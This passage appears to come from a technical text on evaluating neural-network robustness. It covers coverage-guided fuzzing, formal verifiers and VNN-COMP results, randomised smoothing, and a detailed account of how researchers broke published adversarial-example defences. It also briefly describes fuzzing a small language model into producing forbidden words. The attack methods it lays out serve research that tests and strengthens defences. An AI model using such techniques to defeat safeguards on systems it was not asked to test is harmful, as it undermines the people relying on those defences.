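Pei and colleagues proposed a coverage measure for networks. A neuron is a small unit that computes one number from the numbers it receives, and they call it activated if its output exceeds a threshold $t$. The neuron coverage of a set of test inputs $T$ is the share of the network's neurons $N$ that at least one input activates:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

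Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same input covers four neurons at a threshold of 0 but only one at 0.75.

To recognise errors without a person labelling every image, DeepXplore compares several models trained for the same task. If two models disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong. The tool starts from an input that all the models put in the same class $c$ and picks one model, $F_j$, at random. It also picks a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far. It then changes the input by gradient ascent to increase

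$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the confidence of model $k$ in class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms keep the other models at their original answer while pushing $F_j$ away from it, and the last term raises coverage. After each step, the tool enforces rules that keep the input realistic. For images, the rules might allow only brightening or darkening the whole picture. For Android apps, they allow the tool to add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, but not to remove any.

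Pei and colleagues tested 15 models, three on each of five datasets, with 2,000 starting inputs per run. The table gives the range across the three models for each dataset. The last column shows the neuron coverage of ten random test inputs at a threshold of 0.75.

| Dataset | Inputs found that cause disagreement | Neuron coverage of ten random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 827–1,968 | 25.7–33.1% |
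| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,969–1,996 | 0.3–1.5% |
| Driving video | 1,720–1,930 | 2.5–3.9% |
| PDF malware | 789–1,253 | 17.3–19.8% |
| Android malware | 2,000 | 10.0–28.6% |

On average, the tool found one such input per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving model steered left on a road scene but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. The ten random inputs had run all of the Python code for every model, so ordinary code coverage could not have guided the search.

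It is unclear whether neuron coverage guided DeepXplore's search. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on MNIST three times with the coverage term and three times without it. With the term, coverage rose by only about one percentage point, and the tool found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements between models. They considered this worthwhile because the inputs became more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance between the new images and their starting images, which also grows when the changes are larger. Larger changes would not help an evaluator working under a strict limit on pixel changes.

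### TensorFuzz: any unfamiliar state counts as new

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, followed the design of AFL more closely. They explain that code coverage, which guides an ordinary fuzzer, is of little use in a neural network, because the network is mostly matrix multiplications that run the same instructions whatever numbers they multiply. They considered neuron coverage a poor replacement because it is too easy to satisfy, and cite earlier work in which 25 random MNIST images activated nearly every neuron in a classifier.

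TensorFuzz instead records a list of activations for each input, often just the outputs of the last layer or the one before it. For each new input, the tool finds the nearest list already in the corpus. If the distance between the two lists exceeds a set amount, the input counts as new coverage and the tool keeps it. To make new inputs, the tool uses no gradients and instead adds random noise to an image or inserts, deletes or replaces a character in a text.

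Odena and Goodfellow tried three kinds of error:

- **Numerical failures.** They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula that could produce "not a number" in place of a result. No image in the dataset triggered it. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random search failed in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.
- **Rounding differences.** They cut a 32-bit classifier down to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. When the tool could change each pixel by up to 0.4, it found a disagreement near 70% of the images it tried, and random search with the same number of changes found none.
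- **Unwanted text.** They gave a small language model trained on Shakespeare a list of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got it to produce six of them and random search got one. Both methods made it repeat words.

In each case a program could recognise the error without knowing the right answer. The experiments also compare the tool only with random search. That comparison is fair for numerical failures. Odena and Goodfellow point out that a model's output gives no measure of how close it is to "not a number", so a gradient search would have nothing to follow. But a gradient search was possible for the two digit classifiers, and DeepXplore had already used one to find disagreements.

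### Tests of the coverage measure itself

Other groups soon built tools that use finer versions of neuron coverage. *RobOT* (2021) describes two of them. DeepHunter picks random starting inputs and fuzzes them, and ADAPT switches between strategies to raise coverage. All these tools are based on the assumption that tests with higher coverage are better.

An early objection was that the tools' success had little to do with high coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the coverage measures divide up. The short paper concludes that earlier tools probably found errors because they were searching for adversarial inputs.

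Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption on a larger scale. They modified two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, by adding a term that rewards spreading a layer's activity evenly over its neurons, which raises coverage. They ran the modified attacks on eight networks trained on digits, small colour photographs or driving video. They varied the weight of the new term and the attack settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For each suite, they measured coverage at four thresholds, the attack success rate, how natural the images looked and how evenly the model's predictions were spread over the classes.

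Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 possible correlations between coverage and attack success. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or above), while 33 were negative and eight had no value. The two strongly positive correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same ten-layer network under the Carlini–Wagner attack. That network's correlation was −0.67 when the threshold was zero. The average attack success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% when the term had its largest weight.

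Part of that fall is unsurprising, because the new term competes with the attack's own loss, and almost any unrelated goal would weaken an attack if it carried enough weight. The experiment therefore shows that maximising coverage is a poor way to find errors. It is weaker evidence about TensorFuzz, which never maximises coverage and only uses it to decide which inputs to keep. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they don't consider neuron coverage useless, and that they are warning against using it as an objective.

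Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined the easy ways a search can raise coverage. In one digit experiment, an attack raised coverage by about 40%, but the model then labelled 45% of the images "8". Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make every image resemble an 8. When they reran DeepXplore and DeepTest, a related tool for driving models, many of the generated road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. No driver could steer correctly from a blank image, so these errors are not evidence of a flaw in the model.

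Another problem is that neuron coverage does not record whether neurons were active at the same time. Pei and colleagues motivate the measure with a picture of a clown, whose red nose might activate a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron together and lead a network to mistake the face for a car. But pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would already cover both neurons. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and full coverage may need only the one in which every neuron is active.

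Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided generation with gradient-based attacks in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that DeepHunter was less effective than PGD, and that retraining models on its examples raised coverage without a matching rise in model quality.

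### Newer measures

Researchers responded with new measures, including NLC, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023. NLC measures how widely each neuron's outputs vary across the tests and how the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together, rather than whether each output passes a threshold. In its developers' experiments, it outperformed earlier measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC measures coverage at all. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes both original tests. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the order of the tests matters. The score is 62.5 if the ±5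 tests come first, because all four count, but 100 if the ±10 tests come first, because the other two are ignored. In experiments on real networks, reordering the same tests lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also dispute how researchers judge such measures. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of adversarial examples should score higher than ordinary test images. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, because a set made up entirely of extreme cases may find many errors while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. This is a reasonable argument for using coverage to describe a test set, and it makes the result of Harel-Canada and colleagues less damaging to coverage, but it gives someone attacking a defence little reason to pursue coverage.

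Input domain coverage, one of the newer measures, uses a separate network to reduce each input to a few underlying features, then counts how many combinations of those features the tests include. It does not use the tested network's neurons at all. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. They still see a role for NLC in guiding automatic test generation, and they consider that part of Yuan and colleagues' experiments well designed.

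### Where the comparison with software breaks down

In the deadbeef program, the bug sits in code that ordinary inputs never reach. A neural network has no such code, since nearly every input runs every layer, and the same instructions produce both right and wrong labels. The DeepXplore results are weak evidence that errors don't depend on reaching unused neurons either. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, so adversarial examples, which are designed to cause errors, covered hardly more neurons than random test images did.

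New coverage also stops being a sign of progress. In the program, only the correct byte opens a new branch. But a larger version of the rounded model from the first section, with 20 coordinates, has about 3.5 billion distinct inputs within the bound, because each coordinate can round down, stay put or round up. A fuzzer that keeps whatever is new will save a step away from the wrong answer as readily as a step towards it. Requiring a minimum distance between saved inputs reduces their number but doesn't show which way to search. TensorFuzz did beat random search, so novelty helps somewhat, but it doesn't give the direction that a usable gradient would.

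Finally, a wrong label is harder to detect than a crash, because the model returns an answer in the usual form and someone has to know that it is wrong. Image defences partly avoid this difficulty because their threat model assumes that the original label still applies if the change is small enough. That assumption fails when a tool keeps the label but changes the image too much, as in the blank road scenes.

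### What still works

The search takes little computation compared with training. Pei and colleagues report that training one of their ImageNet models can take seven days on a single graphics card, while computing a prediction and its gradient takes about 120 milliseconds per image. TensorFuzz changes and runs inputs in batches to make full use of such hardware, and *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) continues this line of work. But on full-sized images, random changes are still much less effective than following a gradient, so fuzzing is better suited to finding errors that have no gradient to follow than to finding adversarial images.

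Comparing two systems on the same input has held up better than neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled as 1s. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first model classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled 9s. The method needs two models that differ enough. When the training sets of two small digit classifiers differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. Harel-Canada and colleagues add that training several models for comparison becomes less practical as models grow.

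An evaluator of a defence usually already has the undefended model to compare it with. In the three-coordinate example, the input $(0.54, 0.26, 0.04)$ lies within the bound around $x$. The undefended model gives it a score of 0.14 and correctly outputs "yes". The defended model rounds it to $(0.5, 0.3, 0.0)$, gives it a score of −0.1 and outputs "no". Running both models on this input shows that the defence has introduced an error. The comparison would miss the error at $(0.5, 0.3, 0.0)$, where both models wrongly output "no".

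## Static analysis: proving that no attack exists within a bound

The attacks and fuzzers described so far run a model and test only the inputs they try. Static analysis instead uses the model's code and weights to reason about all allowed inputs at once. When it succeeds for a classifier, it gives a certified bound within which no change to the input alters the predicted class.

Goodfellow and Papernot argue that security needs proofs, because testing gives only a lower bound on how often a model fails and a proof can give an upper bound. They thought testing was enough while models still broke easily, but expected verification to become necessary once defences improved.

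### Missed bugs and false alarms

In ordinary software, a static analyser might check that a program never reads past the end of a list. Suppose the list has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and the program reads entry $i$. If the analyser shows from the code that $i$ is always between 0 and 7, it has proved the read safe. If it can only show that $i$ is between 0 and 12, it raises an alarm, even if $i$ never actually exceeds 7.

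An analyser is sound if it never declares a faulty program safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite and correct answer. No analyser can be both sound and complete for every program, so designers have to choose. An analyser that skips difficult code misses bugs, while a sound one that overestimates what a program can do raises false alarms. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a lecture on checking generated code, Vojdani (2026) lists these false alarms as the weakness of sound static analysis.

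Neural networks are in one respect easier to analyse than general programs, because a typical classifier performs a fixed sequence of operations. Static analysis can therefore in principle determine exactly whether an attack exists within the bound, but the computation can take too long.

### Passing intervals through a model

The simplest method is interval propagation. It replaces each input by the range of values the attacker could give it, then works out the range of every later quantity. The linear model from the first section has weights $(1, -2, 3)$ and gives the input $(0.6, 0.2, 0.1)$ a score of 0.5, which means "yes". If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, the score lies in

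$$[\,0.5 - 6\epsilon,\ 0.5 + 6\epsilon\,]$$

because the sizes of the weights add up to 6. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the range is $[-0.1, 1.1]$. It includes negative scores, so the method certifies nothing, and rightly, since PGD found an input that scores −0.1. At $\epsilon = 0.08$ the lower end is 0.02, so every allowed input gets a "yes". No attack can succeed within that bound, and nobody has to try one.

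Masked gradients do not affect this method, because it doesn't use gradients. PGD found no attack on the version of the model that rounds its inputs. But at $\epsilon = 0.08$ the first coordinate can be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68, which rounds to between 0.5 and 0.7. The ranges of the other two coordinates widen in the same way, so interval propagation again gives a score range of $[-0.1, 1.1]$ and certification fails. At $\epsilon = 0.04$ every coordinate rounds back to its original value, so the method certifies a score of exactly 0.5.

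Intervals are exact for a single linear formula, but they become too wide when the same value enters a calculation twice. Most image classifiers use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Consider

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x) + 0.1 \quad \text{for } x \in [0.4, 0.6]$$

The true value of $y$ is always 0.1. Interval propagation gives each ReLU the range $[0.4, 0.6]$ but does not track that the two are equal. It therefore puts their difference in $[-0.2, 0.2]$ and $y$ in $[-0.1, 0.3]$. If a negative $y$ means a wrong answer, the analysis raises a false alarm.

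Splitting the input range can tighten the bounds. The method gives $[0, 0.2]$ for $x$ in both $[0.4, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 0.6]$, which is just enough to prove that $y$ is never negative. But halving the range of every value in a 3,072-value image even once would create $2^{3072}$ pieces, so practical verifiers need better ways to tighten their bounds.

### Exact solving: Reluplex

A ReLU has two modes, passing its input on or giving zero. Once a verifier has fixed the mode of every ReLU, the network is a linear function and a standard solver can find its lowest score. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of modes, so trying them all is feasible only for tiny networks.

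Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, postpones these choices. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and looks for values that satisfy the linear parts of the problem. It then repairs the ReLUs whose output does not match their input, and splits one into its two modes only when repairs keep failing. If it finds consistent values, it has found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it rules out every case, the property is proved.

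According to Goodfellow and Papernot, the first verifier for neural networks could handle one hidden layer with fewer than a dozen neurons. A later one could handle large image classifiers by assuming that only some neurons matter for each input, but it could miss an adversarial example that used one of the ignored neurons. Reluplex made no such assumption. It was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the original questions about these networks took days to answer and that runs on others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

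### Abstract interpretation: AI2

Abstract interpretation, a method from ordinary program analysis, replaces the exact set of values a program can produce with a simpler shape that contains it, such as an interval. The analyser passes this shape through each operation and enlarges it wherever the exact result would be too complicated. AI2, a tool that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2018, brought the method to image classifiers and could also use zonotopes, which record how different values depend on the same unknowns.

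A zonotope removes the false alarm above. It writes $x$ as $0.5 + 0.1e$, where $e$ is an unknown between −1 and 1. Both ReLUs then output $0.5 + 0.1e$, the two expressions cancel, and $y$ is exactly 0.1. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the analyser adds a new unknown to cover both cases, so the shape loosens as it passes through more layers. AI2 was sound but incomplete, and it gave no answer if the final shape was too loose.

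Newer tools combine such shapes with splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one, PyRAT. Its developers say that its bounds always contain the true values and that it will always settle a question about a ReLU network if it has enough time.

### Linear bounds and branching: α,β-CROWN

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

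$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{relu}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l} \quad \text{for any } \alpha \in [0,1]$$

With these lines in place of the ReLUs, the verifier can bound the network's output by a linear function of its input, which is easy to minimise.

The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line determines how tight the bound is. For example, let $y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - 0.5x + 0.1$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The true minimum of $y$ is 0.1. Replacing $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ with the lower line $\alpha x$ gives $y \ge (\alpha - 0.5)x + 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, this only shows that $y$ is at least −0.4, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ it gives exactly 0.1. The verifier searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a poor search can lead to a false alarm but not to a false proof. In an attack, by contrast, a poor gradient search makes a weak defence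 look strong.

If the best bound is still too loose, the verifier branches. It picks an uncertain ReLU and computes new bounds for each of its two modes, using the fact that the sign of the ReLU's input is fixed in each mode. In the example, splitting at $x = 0$ gives a minimum of 0.1 on both sides. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. It processes many cases at once on a graphics card.

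Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois leads the team behind the tool. In *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, Wyllie (2024) reports the tool's fourth consecutive win at VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. It won again in 2025 and 2026.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Each question in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the 24 benchmarks.

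| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 80% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
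| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The benchmark for VGG-16, an image classifier, has only 18 questions, and some of them let the attacker change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The designers of their benchmark also made it deliberately hard by removing every image that PGD could attack or a simpler verifier could certify. Even so, the allowed change per pixel was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual 0.031.

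A question also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property being checked. All 36 answers on the traffic-sign benchmark were counterexamples.

Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 questions. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which shows that a language model can help build a competitive verifier when experts direct it.

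### When verifiers are wrong

A proof removes the need for a skilled attacker only if the verifier's code is correct. Organisers of verification competitions usually don't know the right answers in advance. They accept a counterexample after running it through the network, but they can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues marked 955 of Agate's answers as incorrect, 94 of NeuralSAT's, 58 of nnenum's and one of α,β-CROWN's. They found no errors in Vibecheck's answers. These totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous than false proofs because anyone can check them. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

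The scoring can do little to detect false proofs on the vision transformer benchmark. ACT, which finished tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN managed only 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had already removed images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

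SoundnessBench is a better check. The α,β-CROWN team built it by training networks to have counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. Every question in the 2025 version had such a counterexample, so any claimed proof was probably the result of a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. On the 60 questions of the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and gave one incorrect answer, its only incorrect answer in the main track. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs PGD and then computes simple bounds, found no counterexamples. A verifier can therefore find failures that a standard attack misses, though the winning team had an advantage because it designed the test.

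Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a score proved to be barely positive could come out negative on a real machine. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the input limits exactly. If its output met the property's failure condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it still earned points, but the organisers could not use it to overturn a proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural-network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software that actually runs. It offers 912 test problems, written in plain C, for tools that analyse the rounded arithmetic directly.

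The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. This requirement would matter most for tools like Vibecheck, whose code came mostly from a language model.

### Randomised smoothing: a statistical guarantee

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. Its standard form, from Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in 2019, turns any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can shift the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a large enough majority cannot disappear. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and at least a share $p > 1/2$ of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer, then no change of Euclidean length less than

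$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$.

Nobody can test all possible noisy copies, so an evaluator estimates $p$ from a sample. Suppose $\sigma = 0.1$ and the linear model classifies 909 of 1,000 noisy copies of the three-coordinate input as "yes". With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least about 0.88, which gives a radius of about 0.12. This is slightly smaller than the true distance to the nearest wrong answer, 0.134. The guarantee also carries a one-in-a-thousand risk that the sample was misleading, a risk that a correct proof by Reluplex does not carry.

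The method works for very large networks because it only needs to run them. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so whoever deploys it must also run many noisy copies of each input. The radius is also a Euclidean distance, whereas the usual bound limits the change to each value separately. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and all of 100,000 noisy copies of a small colour image get the same answer, the radius is about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that is a change of only 0.017 to each. Covering the usual limit of 0.031 per value would take a radius of about 1.7. More noise gives a larger radius for the same majority, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

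### What a certificate settles

A correct certificate proves that a model keeps its answer on a given image under every change within a given bound. No attack within that bound can succeed, so readers do not have to judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough to find one. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with such a proof, can only understate the true robust accuracy, while accuracy measured by attacks can only overstate it.

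When a verifier runs out of time on many images, a network's true robust accuracy can remain uncertain by many percentage points. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six classifiers with a method designed to make certification possible, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per model. One network for small colour images classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3% of the images. The wider network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%, so it could be more robust than the first. Running the verifier to its time limit on those unfinished images alone would take more than 16 days on one machine.

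Certification also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. At the usual bound of 8/255, or 0.031, the better of Kaulen's two networks had a certified accuracy of 35.5% and got only 57.2% of unaltered images right, compared with well over 90% for ordinary classifiers.

A failure to certify is not evidence of weakness either, because a timeout, like a failed attack, may reflect how the model was built rather than how robust it is. Relusplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network into one that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. It replaces ReLUs whose mode is certain with ones whose mode is not. NeuralSAT solved 90% of the benchmark based on these networks, though the two leading tools solved all of it.

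### What it leaves open

Goodfellow and Papernot argued for verification but had doubts about it. A verifier checks only the neighbourhoods of chosen images, and nobody can list every image a model will receive. The usual neighbourhood is also somewhat arbitrary, since the real set of images with the same label is larger and less regular than a small limit per pixel allows. A proof for changes of up to 0.031 per pixel does not cover a rotated photograph, or a single pixel that changes by 0.5. They also considered that no model might ever be both fully accurate and fully robust, in which case a verifier would have nothing to certify. They suggested that methods closer to testing, such as fuzzing, might then provide partial assurance.

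Defences with extra parts can be hard to verify. To verify a classifier behind a detector, a tool has to show that no allowed input both fools the classifier and passes the detector. This is possible if both parts are networks of a kind the tool supports. One competition benchmark already has tools verify an image generator joined to a second network. But a purifier that adds random noise, or repeats an inner loop until the image looks clean, lacks the fixed sequence of operations that these tools require. Randomised smoothing could still treat such a defence as a single unit, but it would certify the smoothed version rather than the published one.

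Language models have no agreed measure of distance between inputs, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The designers of the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP worked around this by rewording each sentence in several ways, using a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drawing the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then checks whether a small network gives the same label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But it analysed only the small network, which has 128 hidden neurons, and not the language model that produced the numbers. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, and an attacker's rewording may fall outside the box.

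## Thirteen defences broken by hand in 2020

Evaluators can judge a defence that lacks a certified bound only by attacking it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry, describes in detail how the four broke the thirteen defences mentioned in the first section. It concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Any automated tool has to compete with four very experienced attackers who, according to Carlini, finished the work in two months, or less than five days per defence.

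### How they chose and attacked the defences

The team chose defences that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, and that each illustrated a different idea. It reported on every defence it had chosen, including a few that turned out to fail in similar ways. Code for all thirteen was available, either publicly or on request. The developers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

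The team chose the thirteen defences for their teaching value, so breaking all of them doesn't show what share of published defences fail. One NeurIPS reviewer of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) noted that the selection mostly left out defences that rely on training with adversarial examples, the approach that had held up best. Carlini also thought that conferences favoured papers claiming strong results under every threat model, so accepted papers may overstate their defences more than others do.

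Carlini counted three papers without an adaptive attack, but there may be four, judging by the team's write-ups. The fourth is borderline, because its designers adjusted the gradient to suit their defence but otherwise ran standard attacks.

For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper, guessed where the defence might be weak and checked the guess against the code. They then wrote a loss function that gradient descent could optimise, ran the attack and revised it when it failed. Earlier attack papers had usually shown only the final, successful attack. The team described their attempts in order, including the failed ones, so that readers could learn the method.

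### k-Winners Take All

This defence replaces the ordinary ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, with a function that keeps the $k$ largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 1 and two neurons output 0.50 and 0.49, the layer passes on (0.50, 0). If a tiny change to the image turns the outputs into 0.49 and 0.50, the layer passes on (0, 0.50), and the later layers receive a quite different input. The gradient describes only what happens before the switch. Gradient masking is usually accidental, but here it was deliberate.

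The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on small colour images at the usual bound of 8/255, for a model that they had also trained on adversarial examples. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also tried adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack possible without a gradient. But networks that start from different random weights can differ greatly internally, so examples made for one often fail to fool another. The designers did not try attacks that query the defended model and use only its scores or labels.

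Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to succeed only by luck. They then plotted the loss around ordinary images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even when they changed the image by no more than 0.1%.

A staircase is flat on every step, but its overall slope is easy to measure over a longer distance. If the loss is $x$ rounded to one decimal place, its gradient at $x = 0.62$ is zero. But the loss rises from 0.4 at $x = 0.42$ to 0.8 at $x = 0.82$, which gives a slope of 1. The team estimated the slope in a similar way from 20,000 random points around the image at each of the attack's 100 steps, which took about two million runs of the model per image.

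Robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The same kind of network keeps over 40% robust accuracy when trained on adversarial examples without the new function, so the defence removed nearly all the robustness that this training provides.

### Error Correcting Codes

This defence uses many yes-or-no classifiers instead of one large classifier. Each learns a different random division of the classes into two groups. The list of answers that the classifiers should give for a class is its codeword, and the defence chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the answers they actually give.

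Suppose four classes have the codewords 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011. Any two differ in at least three places, so an attacker has to fool at least two classifiers at once to change the result. The designers expected this to be difficult because classifiers that learn different tasks should have different weaknesses.

The designers reported 57% robust accuracy at a bound of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a bound of 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, and no model can then score above 10% on ten equally common classes. Yet the designers took these results as evidence that they were not masking gradients, because accuracy dropped quickly as the bound grew.

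Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each classifier ends in a sigmoid, which maps any score into the range from 0 to 1. The code then takes a logarithm, converts the results into probabilities and takes another logarithm to compute the loss. These operations are mathematically smooth, but rounding the results loses information. A score of 20 gives a sigmoid of about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, and the slope computed there is zero.

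The team removed the last sigmoid and the logarithm after it, and switched to a loss based on the gap between two classes' scores. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran each attack five times from different starting points, and kept any success along the way, even if later steps undid it. This took up to 4,500 gradient steps per image and brought accuracy below 5%.

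### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector based on two facts about natural images that seem to conflict. Random noise rarely changes a classifier's prediction, but a gradient attack can change it in very few steps. The detector adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the prediction changes much. It also attacks the image and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps.

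Passing one test makes the other harder to pass. A simple attack leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily pushes it back. If the attacker moves it deeper into the wrong class to resist noise, the detector's own attack needs too many steps to move it out again. Yu and colleagues reported that the detector caught at least 49% of adversarial images on ImageNet, even when the attacker knew how it worked, while wrongly rejecting 20% of ordinary images. They also reported that earlier detectors caught none at that rate of false alarms.

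The defence's original evaluation used an attack that minimised a sum of four terms, one to fool the classifier and three to pass the defence's tests. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four at once, and suspected that the first term dominated because the others had no weights of their own. They also found it odd that, at one bound, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with another, since success rates with the two losses normally differ by a few percentage points.

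This led them to check the code, where they found that PGD lacked the sign operation, which keeps every step the same size. Without it, steps shrink with the gradient, and the gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when a model is confident than when it is undecided. The detector counted steps with the same code, so the count was a poor measure of distance to the boundary. The team thought the detector would probably have worked better with the sign operation, but its designers replied that they had left it out intentionally.

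To break the detector, the team abandoned the four-part loss. They first ran ordinary PGD to get an adversarial image $x'$ that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. They then looked for a suitable point on the straight line back to the original image $x$:

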